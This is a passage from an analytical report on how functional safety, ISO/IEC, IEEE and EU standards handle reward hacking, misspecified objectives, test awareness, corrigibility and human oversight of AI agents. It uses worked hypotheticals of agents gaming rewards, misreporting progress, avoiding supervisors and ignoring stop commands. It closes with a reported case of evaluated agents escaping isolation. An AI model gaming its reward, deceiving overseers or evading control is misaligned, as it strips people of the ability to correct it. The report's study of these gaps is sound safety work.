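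SC 42 accepts monitors that use AI themselves, but expects developers to consider how independent the monitor is from the system it watches. Functional safety engineers routinely ask this question, and it would be useful to ask it about any company that relies on one model to check another. SC 42 also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but simulation can only rule out failures that the simulated scenes would trigger.

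### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin, who works for an engineering firm in Bielefeld, argues that SC 42 had the wrong kind of AI in mind. In the passages he quotes, an AI system consists of a model that holds knowledge, which Ladkin calls an oracle, and an algorithm that queries it, for instance to make a prediction. His counterexample is adaptive control, which NASA began testing in aircraft in the 1990s. In a modified MD-11 airliner, a neural network translated the pilots' normal steering inputs into engine thrust so that they could fly without the usual control surfaces. The network kept learning during the flight.

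An adaptive controller receives information about the vehicle and its surroundings and sends commands to the engines, and its sensors measure the effects. If the commands are wrong, people may die. Ladkin quotes TR 5469's statement that the algorithm itself "does not play a functional safety role" and rejects it for this reason. He concludes that the document will not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

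Some of Ladkin's quotations differ from the published report and seem to come from a draft. The published text no longer contrasts a model with an algorithm in this way, and it makes demonstrating that the model functions correctly part of achieving functional safety. A note also acknowledges that SC 42's diagram of an AI system omits the feedback loops of systems that are tightly integrated into decisions or that change the real world. This weakens Ladkin's objection somewhat, but the note doesn't fill the gap. The rule on learning in use also supports Ladkin, because SC 42's example scheme has no place for a network that keeps adapting and can affect a safety function.

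Ladkin's paper excludes large language models, but his distinction between answering and acting matters even more for AI agents than for aircraft. A model that only answers questions can mislead people, but an agent that edits files or moves money acts directly on the world and then responds to the results.

Ladkin also offers a partial way around the missing specification. He calls a model "vague" if some of the questions it handles have no definite answer, and "accurate" if its answers agree with the real world. A network that picks out abnormal medical scans can be vague and still accurate, and doctors can establish its accuracy by comparing its results with expert judgement and patient outcomes. On this view, engineers don't need a complete specification as long as somebody can recognise a right answer. Somebody often can for scans, but less often for a coding agent's 5,000-line change,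 which may be too long for anyone to read closely.

### The successor to TR 5469

SC 42 and the functional safety committee SC 65A are turning the report into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to the original proposal, reproduced in BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, they are needed because existing general functional safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will contain requirements for the same three situations as TR 5469, and engineers are to use it together with the existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples. ISS's *Artificial intelligence*, a Serbian catalogue entry, shows that Part 3 was at the committee draft stage when a comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

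The change from report to requirements could matter more than any change in content. If Part 1 turned the passage on reward hacking into a "shall" requirement, an assessor could fail a company that had never examined its reward function. The published scope covers "properties, risk factors, processes, methods", which is broad enough to include such a requirement but doesn't guarantee one. An October 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, suggests the direction. Its writer wanted to teach the AI audience about functional safety management, including requirement management and "solid proof of validity of the concept". These are the field's traditional strengths, and they too depend on someone being able to state the requirements.

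### Hazards when nothing has broken

Car engineers ran into the limits of defining risk as failure before most other engineers did. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262, the automotive counterpart of IEC 61508, covers systematic faults and random hardware faults. ISO 21448 adds "functional insufficiencies", which matter especially for functions that depend on cameras, radar or lidar (laser distance measurement).

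An insufficiency can lie in performance, as when low sun dazzles a camera, or in the specification. Suppose the specification for a car's emergency brake requires it to respond to people on foot but doesn't mention wheelchairs. The software matches the specification and every part works, but the car hits a man in a wheelchair. A check against the specification alone would find no failure. Under ISO 21448, the specification is insufficient, and the wheelchair is the "triggering condition" that turned the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Engineers have to look for such conditions, including ones nobody has thought of, and reduce the remaining risk to a reasonable level.

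A misspecified objective can count as an insufficiency under ISO 21448, because the fault lies in what people wrote down and not in an attack or a broken part. The concept covers complete but wrong instructions as well as missing cases, if they lead to a hazard. However, engineers judge the specification by the risk it leaves, not by whether it captures what people wanted. If rewarding a robotaxi for high fares leads it to take passengers the long way round, it has a misspecified objective but no insufficiency under the standard. If the same reward leads it to race through amber lights to reach the next passenger, it has both.

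The two cases also differ in how well engineers can estimate their probability. How often a car meets low sun or a wheelchair depends on the weather and the traffic, so engineers can estimate it by observing ordinary roads. A system with a bad reward may steer toward conditions that increase its reward, as the warehouse planner did with the blind spot, so an estimate from ordinary traffic can be far too low. Long test drives might still expose the behaviour, provided the car drives the same way in tests as it does afterwards.

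ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to the trained model. Simkin (2021) gives its planned scope as undesired behaviour due to functional insufficiencies, systematic faults or random hardware faults, so functional insufficiencies have equal standing with the two older categories. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which developers should derive AI safety requirements: the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, desirable safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation.

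The last of these additions matters most when the objective is misspecified. If a fleet's records show cars racing through amber lights, the developers have to treat this as a source of new requirements, even though the cars are doing what the reward encourages. The list doesn't mention the reward itself, but an engineer could examine the reward in a safety analysis and might then find the problem before the cars were on the road.

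The ISO subcommittee that maintains ISO 26262, which is built around faults, is also responsible for ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. The engineers seem to have widened their idea of danger because driver assistance systems caused accidents that faults couldn't explain. This suggests that a home field's concepts can change quickly when its own products cause harm that those concepts don't cover.

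### Systems outside the scope

Other safety committees have limited the kinds of AI they cover. In aviation, SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are preparing a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. Egawa and Mariani listed it in 2022 as AS6983, and it has since become ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025, and the first edition was to cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. That scope would exclude NASA's MD-11 network and any system that learns from rewards by trial and error, the kind of system in which reward hacking is most familiar.

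The medical example is more recent. ISO/TS 24971-2 explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning in medical devices. iTeh Standards' *Medical devices* (2026) still displays an older abstract that doesn't exclude any particular kind of model. The draft that went to a vote in February 2026 and the final text both contain an exclusion. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the catalogue entry for the edition published that June, states that the document doesn't apply to devices "employing large language models (LLM) or generative AI".

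Timing probably explains this better than the committee's background. The guidance grew out of an American document, AAMI TIR34971. Baird, a member of the ISO working group who also works for Philips, told the software company Enzyme in an interview that the American document was "a snapshot in time" and that generative AI "really wasn't around so much" when it was written.

Safety engineers can reasonably decline to give guidance on systems they don't know how to assess, but the consequences depend on the law around the standard. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before it can sell anything, so a kind of AI with no agreed route to certification probably won't be used in aircraft. A company that builds a dosing assistant on a large language model can still apply ISO 14971 without the guidance, but it has to work out for itself what might go wrong with the model.

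## Values: IEEE, professional ethics and the chapter on superintelligence

Functional safety engineers depend on someone correctly stating what a machine should do. IEEE volunteers worked on that step, and in 2021 IEEE published a standard method for finding out what people value and turning it into requirements. In 2016, other IEEE volunteers wrote a chapter on AI systems that pursue the wrong objective or resist shutdown. The chapter covers alignment-relevant risks more fully than any of the ETSI, ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC documents, but IEEE left it out of the final edition.

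### Engineers who vote as individuals

The foreword to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of IEEE's method, explains that ISO and IEC work through national bodies, while IEEE works through unpaid volunteers, who don't have to be members. The standard lists the names of the 77 people who voted on it, but not their countries or employers. An employer can still influence how an engineer votes, but unlike at ETSI, a large company doesn't get extra votes for its turnover in this kind of ballot.

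IEEE is also a professional society, and its code of ethics binds members personally to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), IEEE's long discussion document on the ethics of AI, similarly places responsibility for an AI system's errors and harm on the people who design, build, test and use it. It holds them responsible even though it concedes that developers probably won't be able to guarantee that the system always behaves as intended, especially if it contains "black-box" components that they don't fully understand.

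Under this principle, an engineer is responsible for a coding agent that edits its own tests, even if nobody attacked the agent and nothing broke. Assigning responsibility doesn't reveal the problem, however. To find it, IEEE recommends keeping records that engineers can examine afterwards, like those from an aircraft's flight recorder, and checking results indirectly when a system remains opaque.

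One engineer, Emil Vlad, proposed passing this responsibility to users. His comment in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, a collection of public comments on the document's second version, suggested that suppliers make AI systems as ethically neutral as possible and let users load their own ethical values as settings. Users would then be responsible, as the owner of a knife is. This might work for a system that does what its settings specify, but not for a benefit claims agent that has learned to close valid claims to raise its score, because no setting controls what the agent learned.

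### What the 2016 chapter warned of

The IEEE Global Initiative, a programme of more than 100 experts in AI, law, philosophy and policy, wrote *Ethically Aligned Design*. Each of the initiative's eight committees contributed a section. One section covered the "safety and beneficence" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at many kinds of task, and superintelligence would far exceed them.

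The IEEE committee began by warning that a system may behave badly if its developers specify its objective function incorrectly or imprecisely. The system may try to gain control of its reward channel, an extreme form of reward hacking. It may stop working properly when conditions change, or try unsafe actions while it learns. A sufficiently capable system is also likely to acquire resources and protect itself, because both help with almost any goal.

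The chapter thus named three of the four alignment-relevant risks in December 2016, sixteen months before SC 42 first met. It came close to the fourth, test awareness. The committee wanted researchers to understand a system well enough to know it would stay safe after moving "from a small testing environment to a large world". But it seems to have been thinking of systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions rather than ones that behave well because they recognise the test.

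The committee recommended research on these problems, tools for understanding how a system reasons, secure testing environments, and designs that fail gracefully. It also asked for "corrigible" systems, which let their operators shut them down and modify them, and help if doing so is difficult.

The committee said developers should think about this early, because some ways of building AI produce systems that are much easier to align than others. It drew a comparison with the programming language C, whose designers chose a way of marking the end of a piece of text that saved memory. That choice made possible the buffer overflow, a type of attack that still affects software today.

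The committee disagreed with security and functional safety engineers about relying on restrictions. A company can prevent an agent from manipulating its operators by restricting the actions available to it, much as ETSI limits permissions and a safety cage limits a robot's speed. In the committee's view, such a system isn't "safe by design" if it still has a strong incentive to manipulate its operators. The committee wanted developers to use restrictions and monitors, but only as a fail-safe for a system that would behave well without them. In 2016 nobody could show that a highly capable system met this standard. The warehouse robot's planner would fail it because it had an incentive to avoid triggering its supervisor.

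The committee also wanted organisations to set up boards of impartial experts to review projects on very capable AI, and to agree in advance which events would trigger a special review. One of its examples was a system "dramatically outperforming expectations". If a coding agent beats its bug-fixing target, managers who follow ISO/IEC 42001 can welcome the result, but a review board that followed the 2016 advice might look at the tests if it considered the margin dramatic enough.

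In another recommendation, the committee departed from professional ethics, whose codes rely on the engineer's character. It advised research teams to minimise how far good outcomes depend on "the virtuousness of the operators", because the moral hazard is large and researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work.

The committee had six members:

- Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and co-chair
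- Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and the software company Cambridge Semantics, also co-chair
- Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley
- Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell
- Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville

Bourgon, Mallah and Flynn worked for organisations concerned with the long-term dangers of AI, and the chapter cites AI safety papers by Christiano and Yampolskiy. Electrical engineering gave them no special reason to write about corrigibility. They could do so at IEEE because it let experts join as individuals, without a national delegation or company membership. The chapter is therefore evidence that a body's membership helps explain what it covers, at least for a discussion document.

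### Three versions of one document

| Version | Structure | Place of AGI and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, December 2016 | Eight sections | A section of seven pages |
| Version 2, December 2017 | Thirteen sections | A section, which the summary lists under "future technology concerns" |
| First edition, 2019 | Eleven chapters | No chapter; the acknowledgements thank the committee |

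The summary of the second version still warned that unintended behaviour would become "increasingly dangerous and difficult to correct" as systems approach and surpass AGI, and that people may be unable to align some designs with human interests. But IEEE now attributed the first warning to "some theories" and headed the topic "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence". The word "alleged" may mean less than it seems to, because the same summary also applies it to technical systems' capacity for autonomy.

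The 2019 version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has no chapter on superintelligence, and its executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Some of its general principles could extend to the dangers of superintelligence. One is that developers should guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of a system in operation, and another requires evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. The summary also calls for standards that ensure effective human control over decisions that people should never delegate to machines. But an engineer who had not read the earlier versions would find no hint in these general clauses that a system might resist correction.

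### Why the chapter disappeared

In the acknowledgements of *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE thanks three committees whose chapters on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality it could not include "for timing reasons". Once IEEE had reviewed and accepted the chapters, it could add them to the document or publish them elsewhere. It does not appear to have published a final version of the AGI chapter since.

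The explanation is believable but incomplete. The committee still existed, since the first edition lists both of its co-chairs, and a January biography from the Future of Life Institute (2019) describes Bourgon as a co-chair. But the AGI section had existed since 2016, and four of the five sections that were new in 2017 made it into the first edition, so a late start can't be the problem. Something must have made this chapter slower to finish or harder to approve than chapters on classical ethics or emotion in computing.

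Consensus may have been the obstacle. In 2017, IEEE planned a vote on which "candidate recommendations" should become recommendations, with criteria based on the document's general principles, which were then human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. A recommendation on corrigibility is harder to derive from that list than one on data consent, because a system that resists shutdown need not violate anybody's rights or involve misuse until something goes wrong. There seems to be no public record of how any vote on the AGI recommendations went, so it is unclear whether this is a case of inherited concepts narrowing what a body covers.

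Doubts about the subject could also have slowed the chapter down. The summary of the second version grouped four topics as future technology concerns, and three of them are the missing chapters. The fourth, on computers that recognise or imitate emotion, survived, and it concerned products already on sale. IEEE had also stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" for the systems it discussed and described many of them as extensions of human intelligence. People who think of AI as an extension of themselves may find it harder to imagine AI working against them.

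Public comments do little to settle the matter. Karen Rivoire, founder of a company called Human Revolutionary, objected to pictures of "men and robots taking over". Vlad thought one of the AGI chapter's recommendations was sound in theory but wrote that managers under cost and schedule pressure often ignore such advice, even for existing automated systems. Vlad wanted laws or economic measures that would make companies bear the cost of accidents. Neither commenter asked IEEE to drop the chapter.

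Weapons, extended reality and AGI have little in common except that all three were speculative or contentious. The most likely explanation is that IEEE ran out of time on chapters its reviewers could not easily agree on.

The chapter would not have bound anyone even if it had survived, because *Ethically Aligned Design* is neither an IEEE standard nor an official position, and IEEE described it as separate from engineers' codes of ethics. To have more effect, the committee's ideas would have had to enter a standard, but none of its six members appears among the working group or the voters for IEEE 7000. By contrast, Sarah Spiekermann, who co-chaired the committee on ethical design methods in 2016, became the working group's vice chair.

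### From values to requirements

The home field of IEEE 7000 is systems engineering, with ethics added, and the standard has less to do with electrical engineering than its publisher's name suggests. The person who wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017 recalls in *Technology and Society* starting from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a standard on the life cycle of engineered systems. *How Value-based Engineering is Life Engineering* traces the underlying method to business informatics, a German discipline that models information systems together with industry.

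IEEE approved the standard in June 2021, and JTC 1's subcommittee on software and systems engineering later adopted it through a fast-track procedure. The standard applies to any product or service, including AI, and has five processes. The table shows how they apply to the benefit claims agent that its provider rewarded for every claim it closed.

| Process | What the team does | Result for the claims agent |
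|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and context exploration | Describes the system, its setting and the people it affects | Tenants, landlords, clerks and the city are stakeholders |
| Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation | Asks stakeholders about benefits and harms, with ethical theories as a guide, and ranks the values | Getting the benefit one is entitled to ranks above speed |
| Ethical requirements definition | Turns the ranked values into requirements | No tenant loses a valid claim because a document is late |
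| Ethical risk-based design | Asks what could defeat each requirement, and derives system requirements from the answers | The agent may record a withdrawal only if the tenant has confirmed it |
| Transparency management | Shares information about values and decisions with stakeholders throughout the project | Tenants can learn how the city ranked entitlement and speed |

This method has an advantage over the other bodies' methods because the team asks about values before anyone has written a reward. A team that spoke to tenants would probably hear about late payslips and would see that a closed claim is not always a success. The same process would suit the video recommender, since viewers could tell its developers that they don't want to lose sleep. A company looking only at viewing time would have no reason to ask about sleep.

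The developers also keep a record of how each value led to a requirement. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), this record shows why an organisation made or rejected a value-based decision and how it ranked value-based features against ordinary ones. If the city later asked why the agent was slower than a competitor's, the provider could point to the tenants' ranking.

The ranking still depends on who takes part, and the organisation chooses the "selected stakeholders" that the standard mentions. It could consult landlords who want quick decisions and leave out tenants who apply by post. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) also discusses responsibility in networks of connected services that no single organisation can easily control. A provider that builds its agent on another company's language model is part of such a network.

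### A correct requirement and the wrong behaviour

Suppose the process works perfectly and the provider rewrites the reward to fit the new requirement. The agent now receives 1 point for every claim it closes. During training, auditors check a share *q* of its closures, and the agent loses *P* points for each wrongful one they find. The average reward for a wrongful closure is

1 − *qP*.

If the auditors check 2 per cent of closures and the penalty is 40 points, a wrongful closure earns an average of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points. The agent still gains from wrongful closures, although everyone agrees on the requirement and the provider has tried to enforce it. Raising the penalty to 100 points brings the average to −1, which removes the gain at that audit rate. But if auditors check only 0.5 per cent of claims that arrive by post, a wrongful closure there earns an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points.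 An agent that learns to distinguish the two kinds of claim will stop wrongly closing online claims but continue wrongly closing postal ones.

In this example, the statement of what people want is right, but the trained agent pursues something else. IEEE 7000 helps with stating what people want, but ISO/IEC/IEEE expressly give no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply values such as fairness and privacy. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. A trained model has no such lines, which makes it hard to extend the chain from values to requirements into the model's behaviour.

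IEEE's volunteer committee on embedding values recognized this difficulty in 2016. It divided the work into identifying a community's norms, implementing them in the system, and evaluating whether the result fits the community. It warned that even after people identify the right norms, "it is not clear how" to build them into a computational architecture. IEEE 7000 gives detailed help with identifying norms but much less with implementing them.

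It does offer some help with the third. According to the IEEE magazine article, a "value register" records whether validation, the check that a finished system serves its purpose, confirmed the expected values. If an expected value doesn't appear in use, or an unexpected one does, the organisation can start a new analysis. Complaints from tenants who applied by post could prompt one for the claims agent. However, this relies on someone noticing the harm, and if an agent behaves well during validation because it recognises the test, the register will record a favourable result.

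IEEE 7000 requires a provider to consider the values relevant to the culture where its system will operate, so an assessor could probably fail one that never considered tenants' values. This makes IEEE 7000 stronger on misspecified objectives than ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves the organisation to set the AI objectives. It would be harder to fail a provider that documented the right values and then trained an agent that did not follow them. IEEE 7000 also has an annex called "Control over AI systems", but it is only informative and about two pages long.

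Defenders of IEEE 7000 can fairly answer that it is a process for designing any product and shouldn't be expected to solve a research problem in machine learning. Even perfect training would be dangerous with the wrong objective. It is still a little surprising that control doesn't have a larger place in the standard, because *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) names fear of uncontrollable AI as one reason institutions and scientists demanded value-based engineering.

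### Transparency, bias and well-being

By the end of 2017, IEEE had eleven standards projects in the 7000 series. They covered the ethical design process, transparency, algorithmic bias, well-being, three kinds of personal data governance, software agents that handle personal data, nudging, and a shared vocabulary for ethical robots. The project most closely related to loss of control was IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design.

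Transparency followed from the responsibility that IEEE places on designers. To explain why accountability is difficult, IEEE's *General Principles* observes that the public often can't discern how an AI system works or what it produces. Nobody can decide which engineer was at fault without being able to reconstruct what the system did. Bias was also a practical concern to address. The 2016 document already warned of systems that disadvantage members of certain groups, and could cite published methods for finding and correcting such effects.

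The focus on well-being came from the initiative's founding purpose. IEEE's volunteers based it on Aristotle's idea of human flourishing, and argued that companies and governments measure success too narrowly, by profit or gross domestic product. According to RAI Toolkit's *IEEE 7010-2020*, IEEE 7010, from 2020, recommends using scientifically valid indices of well-being to assess AI's effects on people, including unintended ones.

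These subjects also suited standards work better than superintelligence did. In 2017 an engineer could test an existing recruitment tool for bias but had no general AI on which to test corrigibility. Timing explains the choice of projects at least as well as the engineers' background does.

The well-being standard could help with the video recommender, since a survey might show that viewers sleep badly. But using the survey as a training target would be risky, because a recommender rewarded for high well-being scores could learn to show the survey mainly to cheerful viewers or to people who had just watched a comedy. The survey is useful as an independent check only as long as the system has no incentive to influence the results.

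### A project on AI models

IEEE returned to the risks of AI models themselves in November 2023, when a working group met to start developing P3395, a standard for safeguards, controls and preventive techniques. The group's white paper, *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024), describes the group as the first IEEE working group in AI standards, which is hard to reconcile with the 7000 series. The group first met three days after the US president issued an executive order on AI, which it credits with providing "important impetus".

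The project's title is broad enough to include reward hacking and loss of control, and "preventive techniques" could cover training methods, which IEEE 7000 does not address. The white paper has a short section on AGI, subtitled "The apocalypse", and another on "doom thinking". Like *Ethically Aligned Design*, it is a non-binding discussion document. IEEE does not appear to have published a standard from the project yet, so companies building AI agents have no P3395 requirements to meet.

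## Control: stop functions, human oversight and agents that exceed their limits

A trained system may do something other than what its developers asked, so people need a way to stop it. Control means rather different things in four standards documents. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability, and an IEEE working group wrote IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design. JTC 21 is drafting prEN 18229, whose part on human oversight supports Article 14 of the AI Act. ETSI's baseline security standard, EN 304 223, includes a principle on human responsibility.

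| Document | What people control | Controller | Means | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | The state an AI system is in | An authorised person or another external agent | Instructions sent through control points | Functional and non-functional tests, then validation, some of it in retrospect |
| IEEE 7009 | An autonomous system that has malfunctioned | Developers, installers and operators | Mechanisms that end the operation safely | Tests and certification on a scale from weak to strong, according to the 2017 plan |
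| prEN 18229-3 | A high-risk system's outputs and operation | "Designated persons" | Review, alerts and monitoring; functions to disregard, override, reverse or stop | Documentation, and tests for over-reliance on the system |
| EN 304 223, Principle 4 | A system's outputs and security risks | People with oversight duties | Oversight capabilities and outputs that people can assess | The developer or operator verifies its own technical measures |

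### Control points and safe states

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) takes its definition of control from engineering. A controller monitors a system's output, compares it with the expected output and corrects any difference. The controller acts through control points, parts of the system's interface such as a switch or a software function. Taking over a set of control points is "engagement", releasing them is "disengagement", and the two together transfer control from one controller to another.

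Suppose a clerk notices that the benefit claims agent is closing valid claims. The clerk takes over the queue and tells the agent to pause, and the agent switches from a deciding state to a waiting state. SC 42 wants designers to plan such states in advance and to consider how much time and energy each intervention takes and what side effects it has. Some side effects are permanent. The clerk can reopen a claim, but a tenant who has already moved out because of a refusal letter may not get the flat back.

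SC 42 sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its state to a controller, and it must be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions.

One part of this scheme suits alignment-relevant risks well. SC 42 separates safety from correct operation, noting that a system can be in an unsafe state "yet still operate as specified". This describes the claims agent with the bad reward, so a controller who follows TS 8200 has grounds to intervene. SC 42 also warns that designers can never list all the states of a deep learning model, and it classes uncertain states as unsafe.

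The specification took its definition of a system's state from ISO 21717, a standard on partly automated driving. Car engineers worry a lot about handovers, because a driver who takes the wheel too late, or thinks the car is still steering, may crash. But they don't have to plan for a car that has learned to keep the driver from taking over.

### Failing safely

The IEEE 7009 project began in 2017 as part of the same ethics programme as IEEE 7000. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the form that authorised the project, justifies it on the grounds that systems that "remain operational after an intended or unintended malfunction" can harm users, society and the environment. The group planned to give developers and operators clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations" and procedures for measuring how safely a system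 fails. It hoped to finish in 2019, but according to IEEE (2024) the standard came out in July 2024.

A graded scale is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. If the claims agent loses its connection to the city's records, it might keep deciding claims from old data, stop without telling anyone, or stop and pass its open cases to a clerk. The agent stops in both of the last two cases, but only passing the cases to a clerk protects the tenants.

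A fail-safe mechanism needs a trigger, however. A lost connection is easy to detect, but an agent that closes valid claims to raise its score is online, responsive and ahead of its target, so a mechanism triggered only by a malfunction may never activate.

IEEE's Reliability Society sponsored the standard jointly with the Computer Society, and reliability engineers usually study parts that wear out and software that crashes. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the working group's chair, Wallace, describes the group's list of published literature, which had grown to 505 sources. The literature search used 40 terms, including "error", "fail-safe", "deviat" and "reliab". None is specific to deception, rewards or shutdown, though "self" and "preser" would have found a paper on self-preservation. Wallace warns that a source on the list did not necessarily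 influence the standard, so the search terms are better evidence of where the engineers looked than of what they concluded.

According to IEEE, the group has since taken on an extension, P7009.1, about interventions when an autonomous system behaves anomalously. "Anomalous" is more useful here than "malfunction" because it doesn't imply that anything has broken.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

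According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to deal with anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

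JTC 21 originally put its human oversight requirements in Part 1 of prEN 18229. In December 2025, guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still listed logging, transparency and human oversight as the subjects of Part 1. The committee has since moved human oversight to Part 3, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of Part 1, covers only logging. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) announced a German consultation on Part 3 that ran from 7 August to 7 October.

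The draft has three kinds of oversight measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. The provider chooses among them by working through risk scenarios, as it would under prEN 18228, and the table of contents published by DIN includes a clause on the time available to react. That time matters a great deal for AI agents. Suppose the claims agent closes a claim every 4 seconds, an alert takes 20 seconds to appear, and the clerk needs another 100 seconds to read it and press stop. Then

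closures before the stop = (20 + 100) / 4 = 30.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies the methods of system safety engineering to AI, proposes a rule that detection and intervention must be faster than the AI system for any action that affects safety. Otherwise, the operator would have to slow the system down or hold back its outputs. For example, the city could delay every closure by two minutes, so that the clerk could cancel all 30 before any tenant noticed. JTC 21 has a clause for cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time, and a provider would need such a rule in those cases.

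Only one heading in the draft mentions testing, and it concerns automation bias, so the test is of the person rather than the machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that methods will range from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI too much. An experiment could slip 50 wrongful closures into the clerk's queue and count how many the clerk catches. The experiment would give better evidence, but it would cost more and have to be repeated for each workplace.

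The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch (2025) examines the assumptions behind human oversight, including that operators are able to do the task and will have "fitting intentions". It would be natural to ask whether the AI agent has fitting intentions as well. SC 42 is drafting its own document on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which, as the title indicates, will contain guidance rather than requirements.

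### Human responsibility in the security standard

Principle 4 of EN 304 223 is called "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", but it mostly concerns oversight. In four provisions that all use "should", ETSI recommends building in capabilities for human oversight, making outputs easy for people to assess, checking that the security controls that the data's custodians requested are in place, and telling users which uses are prohibited.

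The one binding provision, 5.1.4-3, applies "where human oversight is a risk control". It requires the developer or operator to design, verify and maintain technical measures so that the oversight reduces the risk. This is sensible, because a supervisor whose stop button doesn't work can't stop the agent. But the condition lets a company avoid the duty by not relying on oversight. A company that names a supervisor but neglects the stop button would breach a requirement, even though running the agent with no supervision would breach only a recommendation.

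ETSI also requires developers and operators to have tested plans for incident management and for recovery. It recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". If an agent learned to game its scoring in training, restoring an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the same flaw.

### Systems that avoid correction

A stop function can fail because a cable is cut, or because the system under control acts to prevent the stop. Most of the clauses above deal only with the first kind of failure.

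ISO/IEC TS 8200 comes close to the second in its definition of an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". A note gives reasons including interrupted communication, limited resources, security and "system defection". The drafters more likely meant a defect than a literal defection, in which an agent deserts its operator, since nothing else in the document's terms and concepts suggests a system with aims of its own.

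The word "cannot" does little to exclude an agent that keeps working after it receives a stop instruction. In that state the agent does not execute instructions, and it is hard to say what "could but won't" adds when the subject is software. The practical difference between such an agent and a jammed switch is in testing. The switch fails in tests as well as in use, but an agent that recognises a test may stop every time an engineer tries the button, then ignore it in ordinary work. Under the tests in TS 8200, that system would count as controllable.

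The first condition for controllability has a similar weakness, because a controller often learns a system's state from the system itself. SC 42 describes three ways of observing that state: calling a function that returns its values, receiving signals from the system, and watching the system's physical behaviour. An agent that misreports its progress can make the first two unreliable. A software agent has little physical behaviour to watch, so its operator would need an independent record, such as the logs of the servers it uses.

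SC 42's choice of architecture helps more than its definitions do. It treats a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control, and insists that an AI system does not control itself. Control can be exercised through facilities built for the purpose or through the system's ordinary functions. The difference is important for an AI agent because typing "please stop" into its prompt, which uses an ordinary function, works only if the model complies, while cancelling the agent's passwords works regardless. TS 8200 permits both ways of exercising control and doesn't rank them in its general account of control.

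IEEE's authorisation form refers to an "intended" malfunction without specifying whose intention counts, so the phrase could also cover a system that misbehaves on purpose. Sabotage by a person is the more natural reading, especially next to "compromised", a term from security engineering.

No heading in JTC 21's draft on oversight refers to a system that evades its overseers. The EU AI Act, the law behind the draft, does, but only in a recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose. Under *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system responds to its human operator and has constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". None of the four standards' provisions on control departs so plainly from the assumption that the system will cooperate. The recital was written by lawmakers rather than engineers, which is some evidence against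 the view that the engineers' home field limits what these texts can cover. A recital creates no duty, but an assessor could use it to interpret Article 14, and JTC 21 could turn it into a requirement.

ETSI's Principle 4 has nothing comparable. Its clause on permissions, under a different principle, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

People can also lose the ability to stop a system that still responds to a stop command. If a city dismisses its clerks and connects all its benefit payments to the claims agent, stopping the agent would leave thousands of tenants without money, so nobody will do it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* would forbid such dependencies. Where they already exist, it would bar the AI from further safety-relevant actions until the operator can shut it down again. SC 42 expects designers to estimate the cost of control, which at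 least gives them a chance to notice such a dependency.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents were supposed to be isolated and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026).

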